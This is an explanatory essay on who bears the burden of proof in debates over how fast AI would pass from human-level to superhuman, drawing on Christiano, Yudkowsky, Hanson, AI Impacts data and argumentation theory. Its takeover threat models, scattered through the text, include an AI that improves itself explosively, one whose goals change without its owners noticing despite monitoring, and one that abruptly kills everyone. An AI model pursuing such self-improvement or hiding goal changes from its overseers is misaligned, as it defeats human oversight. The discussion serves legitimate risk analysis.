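# Burdens of proof in disputes over AI takeoff speed

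## Takeoff speed and the burden of proof

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers who worry about the risks of advanced AI have long disagreed about how fast this would happen, and the speed affects what anyone could do to prepare. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander explains that a slow takeoff would give people time to test AI systems slightly below human level and bring governments on board, while a fast one would come with little warning.

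The same researchers also disagree, often without saying so, about who has to prove what. A burden of proof is the duty to give enough support for a claim. If that support is missing, the opposing position, called the default or presumption, stands. Some participants treat gradual progress as the default for any technology and ask for a special reason to expect a leap from AI. Others reply that nobody is entitled to assume gradual progress here. Nobody has seen a takeoff, so there is little direct evidence, and whoever sets the default has a large advantage in the argument. Katja Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, called the debate "disappointing in terms of anyone changing anyone else's mind". Disagreement over the default is probably part of the reason.

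### How people have measured takeoff speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by the clock in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, a fast takeoff on his scheme lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Behind the scheme stands a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

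Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected optimization power to increase once AI did most of the work of improving itself, and thought recalcitrance would probably fall. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, but did not rule out a slow one.

Paul Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, defined slow takeoff by economic growth instead of the time between human-level and vastly superhuman AI. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, while doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be very strange by ordinary standards. A takeoff can also be slow by Christiano's definition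 but moderate by Bostrom's, for example if AI doubles world output over four years, human-level AI arrives at the end of them, and vastly superhuman AI follows a year later.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the economic framing in a published exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until an AI abruptly killed everyone, so there would be no acceleration to measure. Output also depends on adoption. Regulators may keep a car off the road even if an AI can drive it, or hold a vaccine in trials even if an AI designed it in an hour. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* also disputes using economic growth as a proxy. The objection has some force, because the four-year doubling could fail to appear for reasons unrelated to any leap in ability. Firms might adopt AI slowly, or the transition might be too short to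 show up in economic data. Proving that AI abilities grow smoothly would therefore not be enough to prove that takeoff will be slow on Christiano's test.

In a post for the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra asks how fast physical technology would advance if AI could do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She measures this by how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make in each calendar year. On the fast view, AI first becomes unfathomably superhuman within months, and then produces centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the feedback loop needs robots and factories as well as software, and the same transformation takes years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the risks of AI expect no takeoff at all. Their default assumption is that growth will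 continue as it has in the past, and both camps in the takeoff debate would have to persuade them otherwise.

Another approach is to look for a break in a trend rather than at speed. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, defines a discontinuity as a single advance that pushes a measure of progress substantially above what past progress would predict. AI Impacts expresses the size of a discontinuity in years of progress at the previous rate. In 2007, for example, chess programs jumped ahead by a little over five years' worth of progress. Extending the old trend requires judgment, and AI Impacts excludes cases where a measure starts from zero, because the first unit of any new product would otherwise count as an infinite leap. Large discontinuities are rare by this measure, so AI Impacts starts from a low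 default probability.

Since 2018, most of the argument has been over whether takeoff will be fast or slow, a distinction that combines several of these measures. A fast takeoff lasts hours to months, and AI has little large-scale economic effect beforehand. In a slow takeoff, weaker AI transforms the economy first, though the takeoff may still last only a few years.

### A jump to human-level AI, or an explosion after it

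"Fast takeoff" can also conflate claims about different periods. Ben Garfinkel's *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020) distinguishes sudden emergence from an explosive aftermath. Sudden emergence is the hypothesis that AI systems will remain mostly inconsequential until an abrupt jump produces artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human ability. An explosive aftermath is a sudden transformation of AI's abilities once AGI exists. The wiki entry *Sudden emergence* describes the jump as a discontinuity "to (rather than from) AGI", and adds that people who speak of a "hard takeoff" often don't make clear which of the two they mean.

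AGI could emerge suddenly without an explosive aftermath, and the reverse is also possible. It might arrive after decades of increasingly useful systems and then improve itself very quickly, or it might appear suddenly and then improve slowly. People and chimpanzees are close biological relatives, yet only people build nuclear plants. If this comparison is evidence about AI, it is evidence that a small change in design can bring a large gain in general ability, which supports sudden emergence. The idea that AI will improve AI supports an explosive aftermath, but AI Impacts points out that such a feedback loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would go only a little faster than the last. Meeting the burden of proof for one hypothesis therefore doesn't meet it for the other.

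### Where the ideas of presumption and burden come from

Modern writing on presumption usually starts with Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century archbishop. Godden and Walton (2007) examine his *Elements of Rhetoric* at length in *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation*. For Whately, a presumption in favour of a view means that the view stands until somebody gives a sufficient reason against it, not that there is "a preponderance of probability in its favour". His examples include the presumption of innocence and a presumption in favour of every existing institution. He also allowed one presumption to rebut another. A reformer who wants to lift some restriction faces the presumption against change, but can answer that every restriction is itself an evil, so its defenders must show it to be necessary. Whately left the choice between competing presumptions to common sense, as Godden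 and Walton complain.

In 1884, Alfred Sidgwick thought that rules about the burden of proof worked only inside institutions with the authority to make such rules. In ordinary argument nobody has that authority, and the only consequences of misplacing the burden are that the claim goes untested and the audience stays unconvinced. To lay the burden on someone else is then, in Sidgwick's words, "to request it as a favour". This objection applies to the takeoff debate, which has no judge. An appeal to the burden of proof there can only be as good as the reasons for placing the burden on one side rather than the other.

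Edna Ullmann-Margalit's "On Presumption" (1983) expands on what such reasons could be. In her account, as Godden and Walton set it out, a presumption rule tells people who have established one fact to proceed as if another were true, unless they find evidence against it. For instance, courts presume that a person is dead after an unexplained absence of a set number of years. Such rules help people who must act on inadequate or conflicting information. But the need to act does not determine which rule to adopt, so whoever picks one must justify it separately, and that justification may rest on evidence, morality or fair procedure.

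Walton (1988), in *Burden of Proof*, defines the burden in a dialogue between two sides as an allocation that sets how strong an argument one side needs to reasonably persuade the other. In one of his examples, a customer who has lost her receipt claims that a dry cleaner lost her dress. The cleaner's books show no record of the dress, and the judge rules for the cleaner because the customer had to prove that she handed it over. If she argued that she must be right because the cleaner cannot prove otherwise, she would commit the fallacy of arguing from ignorance. Either side could point to what the other has failed to prove, and only the allocation of the burden determines which side can soundly argue this way.

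In later work, Walton described how a speaker introduces a presumption into a conversation. If the listener does not object, it binds them both until someone gives a good reason to drop it. Godden and Walton noticed that this gives a shrewd opponent reason to refuse every presumption. A speaker must defend an assertion when someone challenges it, and an opponent can simply reject an assumption. But a speaker can introduce a presumption with as little support as an assumption and then use it in an argument like an assertion. This partly explains why people in the takeoff debate argue over the word "default" before they get to the evidence.

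Common-law courts split the burden of proof into two duties. The burden of production requires a party to bring enough evidence to make an issue worth deciding, and it can pass back and forth during a trial. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the judge or jury remains unconvinced at the end, and it normally stays where it began. People arguing about takeoff often switch between the two. Someone who asks for one reason to expect a leap is demanding production, and the comparison with chimpanzees arguably meets that demand. Someone who objects that a leap has not been shown to be likely is demanding persuasion, which requires a much stronger case.

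The standard of proof is how much support is needed to meet the burden. A claimant in a civil case and a prosecutor in a criminal one both carry the burden of persuasion, but the claimant has to show only that the claim is more likely than not, while the prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Walton's definition of the burden includes the standard. Separating the two is useful because people can agree that believers in a fast takeoff must make the case, yet disagree about whether that case should raise the probability of a fast takeoff to 10% or past 50%.

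### What to believe and what to do

Petar Bodlović (2021), in *On the Differences Between Practical and Cognitive Presumptions*, gives an everyday example of most of these ideas. Anne is about to go out on a cloudy winter day with a 50% chance of rain, and she must decide at once whether to take an umbrella.

Suppose that it rains on one such day in five. Anne's prior, the probability she gives to rain before considering the evidence, is then 20%. She looks out and sees clouds of a kind that is four times as common before rain as on days that stay dry. Four is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. It raises the odds of rain from 1:4 to 1:1, a probability of 50%. Suppose also that getting soaked would be ten times as bad as carrying an umbrella. Anne should then take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is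 above 10%. This is her action threshold, the probability above which acting on a possibility is better than ignoring it.

If the chance of rain is 50%, Anne should not assert that it will rain, but she should clearly take an umbrella. Bodlović calls "it will rain" a practical presumption here, because she acts on it to avoid the greater harm, whether or not she believes it. A cognitive presumption serves the aim of having true beliefs. His example is a man who sees his cat in a tree and trusts his eyes, even though a sceptic reminds him that eyesight can be mistaken. Bodlović argues that evidence that defeats one kind of presumption does not always defeat the other. If a better forecast cuts the chance of rain to 30%, Anne should change her belief but still take the umbrella. If she learns that a gale would wreck any umbrella, she should leave it at home, but she has no reason to change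 her belief about rain. In a starker example from Walton, Larry picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded. He has no evidence that it is, but he sensibly handles it as if it were.

A burden about belief, then, concerns who must supply evidence before others accept that a fast takeoff is likely. A burden about action concerns who must supply reasons before a company or government prepares for one, or holds back because of one. Failing to meet the first burden does not settle what to do, since a fast takeoff may be unlikely but still probable enough to justify action. Nor does a danger become more probable because it deserves preparation. The burdens also fall on different people. Ullmann-Margalit's rules are concerned "not so much with ascertaining the facts as with proceeding on them", and they bind only those who have to proceed. A forecaster can stop at "I don't know", but a government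 deciding whether to allow a training run next month cannot, because inaction is also a decision.

### The dispute from 1965 to 2026

The statistician I. J. Good first made the modern argument in 1965, in a passage that the online chapter *The intelligence explosion* reprints. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every such activity could design even better machines. He wrote that an intelligence explosion, meaning accelerating growth in AI ability from AI improving AI, would "unquestionably" follow, as if little remained to be proved.

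Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the idea at length on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008, and debated it live in 2011. Their exchange gave fast takeoff its nickname, "foom". Much of it concerned how soon a project would reach what Bostrom later called the crossover, the point after which an AI's own work mainly drives its further improvement. Hanson doubted that one project could quickly match the capacity of the rest of the world, and in 2014 he wrote that he still did not get foom.

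The question of defaults became public in February 2018. AI Impacts published its page on discontinuities on the 23rd, and Grace's introduction and Christiano's essay followed on the 24th. Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so a slightly worse AGI would come first and already transform the world. Yudkowsky went through the essay in September 2021 and attacked its starting point as well as its steps. He saw "an argument from ignorance at the core of all this" and accused Christiano of defaulting to smoothness whenever he lacked evidence.

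By 2026 the dispute had moved from forecasting takeoff speed to how AI companies should act. In September, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, arguing that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer. Leaders of other large AI companies soon joined the call, as Kathy Gibson reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026). Amodei's follow-up of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed principles for legislation. It also committed Anthropic to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

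The replies focused on which course should be the default while the danger remains uncertain. Amodei rejected a pause and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible to build, which leaves development as the default. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wanted a pause to start as soon as possible and last while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Development would resume, as slowly as possible, only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He compared the situation to driving through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, where a driver who cannot tell how close the edge is should stop.

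## The view that a sudden jump must be argued for

Robin Hanson, AI Impacts and Paul Christiano have all treated gradual progress as the default for AI, though they support this view in different ways and with very different degrees of confidence.

### Innovation in many small pieces

In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson wrote that most innovation, human and biological, has been incremental. Even unusually rapid progress, as in the industrial revolution, was rarely "lumpy", his word for progress that comes mostly from a few very large advances. He therefore expects AI to bring rapid change, but mostly without singular breakthroughs.

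Hanson discussed the evidence in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. Citations give one measure of how much a field owes to its biggest ideas. The most cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations, and Hanson said that this pattern is the same in every field, even mathematics, where people tend to think of progress as a handful of deep results. The best locomotives have improved in some jumps since about 1800, but the largest jumps make up little of the total improvement. Big ideas also tend to need many small ones before they work, which smooths progress further. He concluded that "the most reasonable default assumption" is that AI will progress as computer science and other technologies have. He granted that AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at Go in 2016, was a jump, but thought it no larger than others in the previous 70 years of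 computing.

Citations are a rough guide here because they show how researchers give credit, not how much each discovery improved anything. Hanson himself allowed that lumpiness might vary between fields "in some more fundamental sense".

Hanson applied the same reasoning to intelligence. Most of the value of tools in firms, schools and industry comes from many specialised ones, so he expects a mind to be a large collection of tools too, none of them fully general. On this view, an AI developer could make a huge leap only if intelligence were an exception, with a few large pieces still to find. Hanson suspects that people who believe it is an exception are picturing a genius like John von Neumann and imagining that about five things in his mind worked better than other people's, not 100,000. That may explain why the belief appeals to academics, but it doesn't show that the belief is false.

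For Hanson, the default about lumps also determines when to start preparing. Suppose that human-level AI is, on average, expected in 200 years. If it will arrive in one unpredictable lump, it has about a half-percent chance of arriving next year, which Hanson agreed would be high enough to act on. If it will arrive through thousands of small advances, the date can't be far from the average, and people will see it coming.

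In the Quillette essay, Hanson put the probability of the "foom" scenario at "much less than one percent". In the scenario he described, an AI finds a way to improve itself that is far faster than any earlier method and works across a very wide range of tasks. It becomes an agent with its own goals, which change radically as it grows, and its owners fail to notice even though they are testing and monitoring a valuable product. He argued that advances are rarely very lumpy, that technologies rarely improve abilities broadly, and that one project rarely keeps a powerful technology secret for long, so a technology with all of these features would be rarer still.

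How much rarer the combination is depends on whether the features tend to occur together. If each had a one in ten chance and they were independent, the combination would have a one in a thousand chance. But a method of self-improvement powerful enough to cause a huge jump would probably improve many abilities at once. If a very lumpy advance had a one in ten chance and, given that, each of the other two features had an even chance, the probability would be 2.5%, or 25 times higher. Hanson's estimate is also for a scenario in which the AI's goals change and its owners don't notice, so someone could accept it and still think a fast takeoff fairly likely.

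### A base rate and a search for exceptions

AI Impacts applied the presumption in two steps. It first set a low default probability of a sudden jump, based in 2018 on a search that had verified only around five advances each equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and had found several other likely ones. It then went through the arguments that AGI is different. To succeed, such an argument must show why a jump is more likely for AGI than for all the other technologies with the same feature.

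One argument for a sudden jump is that AI will improve AI. AI Impacts replied that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast enough and far enough to dominate the world. Anyone who expects an intelligence explosion must therefore explain why this loop would be exceptional. The reply relies on a base rate for feedback loops, but AI Impacts did not give one, and one can't be derived from its count of discontinuities.

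Another argument for a sudden jump is that intelligence may rest on one simple algorithm, since evolution found it fairly quickly and the mental moves needed to play Go might be most of what a large class of intellectual work requires. If researchers are missing a single insight, finding it could bring enormous progress at once. If they already have the algorithm and need only more hardware, one would normally expect steadier progress. AI Impacts answered that people have invented many simple things, yet discontinuities are still rare, so simplicity can't make them very likely. Given that low base rate, anyone who objects that no earlier invention was simple in the relevant way needs a strong reason to think that intelligence is the first.

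One argument for a sudden jump is that AGI might "start high". The base rate covers only jumps in existing trends, so it does not show that large first steps from zero are rare. The first aeroplane, for instance, was 40 feet wide, and nobody had to build one the width of an albatross first. AI Impacts replied that important first steps would also show up in some broader measure that people had already been improving. For example, an AGI that revolutionised the economy would cause a leap in the ability to turn resources into profit. Leaps in existing measures are rare, so the same base rate applies.

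These replies all depend on the assumption that if a feature of AGI were enough to cause a jump, other technologies with that feature would have caused jumps too. This is a fair test when many technologies have the feature. For example, developers can run a huge number of copies of any software as soon as they have one, but a new audio player causes no upheaval, because it replaces one that was slightly worse. This counts against the argument some people make that AGI would bring a sudden change because it could be copied in the same way. The test is much weaker for feedback, because no earlier technology could take over the whole job of inventing its successors.

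AI Impacts called the matter "an open question". Grace found none of the arguments for a jump very compelling, but she knew that many people who had thought about the subject assigned substantial probability to a sudden local takeoff, and she wrote that she was "probably missing things".

### Counting past jumps

The base rate comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a historical study that was last updated substantially in 2020. The researchers looked for inventions that might have caused leaps, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, and gathered historical data on things each invention might have improved. They then measured any jump at each data point. In their example, a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new invention takes it to 800, it has made 100 years' worth of progress at the old rate in five years, which is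 a discontinuity of 95 years. They called a discontinuity robust if they judged that it clearly broke with the past trend.

| Size of jump | Trends with at least one (of 38) | Jumps found |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 years | 20 (53%) | 88 |
| At least 100 years | 15 (39%) | 39 |
| At least 100 years, and robust | 12 (32%) | 14 |

Ten events caused all 14 jumps in the last row. They include the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental ballistic missile.

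The researchers picked trends that they thought likely to contain large jumps, which could make these percentages high even if such jumps are rare. AI Impacts therefore treats the results as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. The true rate could still be higher, since the researchers examined some trends over short periods and may have missed earlier jumps.

The search also changed the researchers' views. In 2015 they offered between $50 and $500 for good examples. According to Discover, they had listed only two large discontinuities by then, nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors. By 2020 they had found 63 events that caused jumps of more than ten years. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) wrote that discontinuities were "more common than I thought previously (though still not that common)". She had taken the difficulty of finding good cases as evidence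 that few existed, but the team later found many where it wasn't particularly looking. So the low default of 2018 came partly from an incomplete search.

The same data also yield very different base rates for different questions. Grace reports that a trend had, on average, a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust discontinuity, but that such discontinuities accounted for about 14% of all progress. The first figure implies a base rate of about 1% for AI making a jump of this size in the next ten years. The 14% figure seems more relevant to whether the stretch of progress that takes AI to human level will come in one jump. Both figures come from trends chosen for their jumps, so they are probably too high for technology in general.

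Nuño Sempere, a researcher who tried to survey technologies without selecting them in this way, put the rate of discontinuities at some point in a technology's history at 24%. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the prior for AI should be lower, perhaps 5%. He argued that people had already worked on AI for 60 years and had probably found many of the easy gains, and that a jump near human level is a more specific prediction than a jump at any point in AI's development.

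### A slightly worse AI comes first

Christiano's 2018 essay gives a reason why progress is usually gradual, so it depends less on counting past cases. If many people are trying to build something, and a slightly worse version is easier to build and almost as useful, someone will finish the worse version first. Christiano therefore did not expect AI to raise economic growth from 3% a year to 3,000% without passing through 30%.

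The profit motive strengthens the argument. Christiano argued that if a company could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, somebody could have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that would merely transform the world, and would have made absurd profits for those six months. He answered the argument from self-improvement similarly, saying that some AI will be mediocre at improving AI before any is great at it, so AI will already be speeding up research before the feedback becomes overwhelming.

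This argument assumes that people are trying hard to make the technology useful. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a company that forgets to have a sales department. When the chief executive finally sets one up, sales leap from almost nothing to millions, but only because nobody had made this obvious improvement earlier. Christiano discounts the comparison between humans and chimpanzees for a similar reason, since evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology. AI companies do compete to make their products useful, so he expects them to make such improvements as soon as they can.

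The historical study gives this argument some support. AI Impacts separated features of a product that are good to have, such as the size of a ship, from measures closer to the product's purpose, such as how much cotton a worker can gin in a day. Large discontinuities appeared in 11 of the 16 trends in product features, but in only 4 of the other 22. None of the six trends that came close to measuring a product's performance had one. Grace writes that the steamship Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and ran at a loss for years. Germany's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air in the First World War, when the previous record was around one mile, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Six trends are not many, but they suggest that jumps are less common in the things people most want to improve.

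Sometimes, though, the slightly worse version is useless. Aeroplanes improved steadily after 1903, but they could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The first non-stop flight, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Grace explains that years of gradual gains in speed showed up in the record all at once when range passed a threshold. Intercontinental missiles caused another such jump in 1957, because an unpowered projectile has to travel at thousands of miles an hour to cross the ocean. AI Impacts had argued that competition should smooth out such thresholds, since manufacturers will spend more and more to reach a valuable one until the cost cancels most of the gain. That would prevent a jump in value for money, but not in speed.

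Smooth progress can also fail Christiano's own test for a slow takeoff, which requires a four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling. A comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple case in which AI can fully replace human labour, so world output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, world output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Over the previous four years, AI has grown from almost nothing to equal human output, which by itself nearly doubles the total. Ordinary growth in human output supplies the rest, so takeoff is slow. If AI output instead quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling starts when AI produces only half as much as people do, and over the previous four years AI has added only about 50% to world output. This takeoff is fast, even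 though it contains no discontinuity. Christiano therefore needs AI's contribution to grow at a moderate rate as well as smoothly, and his argument about slightly worse versions gives little reason to expect that.

AI Impacts searched estimates of past world output for precedents, using a version of the test for longer periods. It rejected one case in which output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but not over the 1,200 years before. The case did not qualify because output had already doubled over the 1,200 years up to 1200. Output had also fallen between 1100 and 1300, so the later growth was partly a recovery.

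Christiano never treated his default as close to certain. Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten in 2022 that Christiano gave a fast takeoff "about a 1/3 chance". Christiano also gave 10 to 20% to the more extreme world that Yudkowsky imagines, far above Hanson's estimate for foom. Later work on gradual takeoff also gave substantial probability to a fast one. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson modelled how long AI would take to go from performing 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to performing all of them. Assuming that AGI arrives by 2100, he gave a 25% probability to less than a year and 50% to less than three years.

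### Whether the base rate fits AI

Whether an invention counts as a jump often depends on what one measures. AI Impacts found that nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight, but weak evidence suggested that they were not clearly more cost-effective than other explosives. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* objected that people choose yield per dollar to make the discontinuity disappear, and said the atom bomb mattered because physics allows a weapon about a million times as energy-dense as chemical explosives. The first transatlantic telegraph cable was a jump of more than 2,000 years for a 140-character message. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so according to Grace a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

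The size of a discontinuity also depends on the curve fitted to past progress. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if they had been growing along a hyperbola, which rises towards infinity at a fixed date. A forecaster who expects AI to follow a hyperbola could see it transform the world within a year and record no discontinuity.

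This makes it hard to draw conclusions about takeoff from discontinuities, because takeoff is about speed. Another finding from the study may be more relevant. Grace noticed that the rate of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and that in 14 of those 15 a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and rose by 5.7 degrees a year after the discovery of a new material in 1987. She called the pattern a quick observation that needed checking. If it is correct, sudden accelerations are fairly common even though large jumps are rare in any given year, and someone who predicts that AI progress will suddenly speed up has less to explain than someone who predicts a single leap.

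Leaving out first steps from zero distorts the base rate less than it might seem to. The count still includes the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first non-stop transatlantic flight, because people had long been trying to cross the Atlantic faster. The exclusion matters only if AGI would do something important that no existing measure covers. Most of what AGI might do can already be measured, because humans do it now, so AI Impacts seems right that a large effect would show up somewhere. But that is a point about recording a leap, and a broad measure can still leap when something wholly new overtakes everything before it, as the telegraph did.

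The hardest question is whether general intelligence belongs with ordinary technologies. A reference class is the set of past cases used to calculate a base rate. Astral Codex Ten describes the two sides trading reference classes, which it calls "reference class tennis". Christiano prefers the industrial revolution, computers, ships and chess programs, while Yudkowsky prefers nuclear weapons, Bitcoin, the Wright brothers and the evolution of humans from apes. The study did include two trends in AI, chess ratings and errors in recognising images, and found no discontinuity of more than ten years in either. But Grace points out that two isn't very many, and each measures a single skill, so they can't show what happens when a system becomes general.

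Shah defended the ordinary reference class by arguing that nuclear weapons depended on entirely new physics, and he saw nothing comparable in AI. Someone who thinks general intelligence differs in kind from what present AI systems do would disagree and expect a jump more like the bomb. Choosing the class therefore means taking a position on how intelligence works, which is much of what the two sides dispute. Yudkowsky's complaint that Christiano had smuggled in smooth progress as a default is largely about this choice.

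## The view that smooth progress must be argued for

Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse AI will come before a very powerful one, but denies that its effect must be only slightly smaller. In his published 2021 exchange with Christiano, he distinguished the technology inside a system, the system's abilities, and its effect on the world, and argued that one can rise steadily while another jumps. For example, the first nuclear reactor was almost able to sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none that flew 80% slower. Yudkowsky also asked which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon.

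Christiano's slow takeoff therefore requires more than a series of gradually better systems. It requires AI that is general enough to double world output in four years but doesn't lead to something vastly more powerful within that time. Yudkowsky regards this as a specific prediction about how technology turns into effects, and thinks anyone who makes it should have to support it. His description of it as "asking for a specific miracle" goes too far, since many different mixtures of AI systems could raise output that much. But slow takeoff is still a prediction, and the existence of a slightly worse AI doesn't guarantee it.

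### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's main evidence is that humans and chimpanzees have similar brains but very different effects on the world. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) puts the human cortex at roughly four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, with most of the neural architecture in common. Natural selection had time to add only a modest number of genes. It never favored skill at nuclear engineering, but the abilities that helped early humans chip handaxes and outwit each other were general enough for physics, chemistry and metallurgy. He infers that a small change to a mind that can handle a chimpanzee's problems can produce one that handles a far wider range.

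This shows that such a step is possible, but not how common such steps are or whether AI developers will reach one before weaker systems have changed the economy. Yudkowsky himself allowed that modern AI might take a somewhat smoother path. Its usual training method, gradient descent, makes a huge number of small adjustments to a system, which lets the system pick up many shallow patterns from large datasets.

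Seven million years of intermediate species separate chimpanzees from humans. Astral Codex Ten converts that span to AI's timescale. If animal evolution began about 500 million years ago and AI research in 1955, seven million years of evolution correspond to about one year of AI research. A chimpanzee-level AI would then come only a year before a human-level one, so a four-year doubling could not fit between them. Scott Alexander calls the comparison "very very unlikely and forced", and the pace of engineering is not tied to that of evolution. Still, the comparison shows that a transition can have many intermediate steps and be over too quickly for anyone to use them.

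It is also hard to tell how much of the gap comes from better brains. There are far more humans than chimpanzees, and humans can talk and write, so a nuclear plant draws on what many people learned over centuries. If the main change was that knowledge began to accumulate, it may have been a one-time gain that AI cannot repeat. Yudkowsky replied to this objection in 2013 that humans may have only just crossed the threshold, and that AIs could copy themselves and pass on complete skills, which people can't do. But he described a model in which going from no sharing of knowledge to a little brings most of the benefit, and he had no measurement that could rule it out.

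### A reactor just below and just above the threshold

Christiano had argued that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that a small difference in a feedback loop can completely change the result, and gave the example of a nuclear pile, an early type of reactor. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. Two piles that start with a million neutrons and differ by only 0.002 in k develop as follows:

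| Generation | Neutrons if k = 0.999 | Neutrons if k = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999,000 | 1,001,000 |
| 10 | 990,000 | 1,010,000 |
| 100 | 905,000 | 1,105,000 |
| 1,000 | 368,000 | 2,717,000 |
| 10,000 | 45 | 21.9 billion |

One reaction dies out, and the other grows until something stops it. But growth at k = 1.001 begins very slowly. The number of neutrons takes 694 generations to double, and after ten generations the two piles differ by only 2%. Crossing the threshold causes a sudden jump only if k goes well above 1 or the generations are very short.

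The first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, shows how much the length of a generation affects the speed of growth. Enrico Fermi's team slowly pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile until k reached 1.0006. The neutron level then doubled every two minutes until they shut the pile down 28 minutes later. It grew this slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. According to Yudkowsky, if k had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

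For AI, k would measure how much further improvement each improvement makes possible, and the length of a generation would depend on the kind of improvement. An AI could rewrite its own software or rent more servers quickly, but building a new chip factory takes years. Yudkowsky's fast scenario requires large returns from the quick kinds of improvement. He wrote in a footnote that he intended no argument by analogy, and the pile works best as a counterexample to the claim that a gradual increase in the ability to self-improve must lead to gradual results. It can't be used to predict how fast k will rise for AI.

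The pile also supports the gradualists in one respect. Below the threshold, it still multiplies neutrons that come from outside. Each one leads to 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) neutrons in total, which is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. In Chicago, the neutron level rose and settled at a higher value each time the rod was pulled out a little more. Human researchers could be the outside source for an AI that can't yet sustain its own improvement. The AI could still multiply their work many times over, and they would notice. Whether this gave them useful warning would depend on whether k took years or days to climb from 0.9 to 1.

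Christiano expects AI takeoff to take years. In his 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, he argued that AI will overtake human researchers when it is roughly as fast as they are, so its impact should then take about a year to double, rather than weeks. He thought culture had similarly overtaken biological evolution when the two were about equally fast. Once AI had doubled the pace of AI research, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to only a year. So Christiano also expects something like an explosion, but after a slower period. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure when the speeds are equal, and asked when exactly hominid intelligence had been as fast as evolution.

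### What the historical record supports

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* was Yudkowsky's attempt to replace such intuitions with evidence. He asked how much a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself, which he called the returns on cognitive reinvestment. The historical evidence seems mixed. A fixed chess program needs exponentially more computing power for each steady gain in its rating. Chipmakers, by contrast, turned exponentially growing investment into even faster growth in computing power. The number of scientific papers has also grown exponentially, but Yudkowsky doubted that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He concluded that no single law of growth covers all these cases, and that forecasters should look for causes that explain each of them instead of choosing one as the model for AI.

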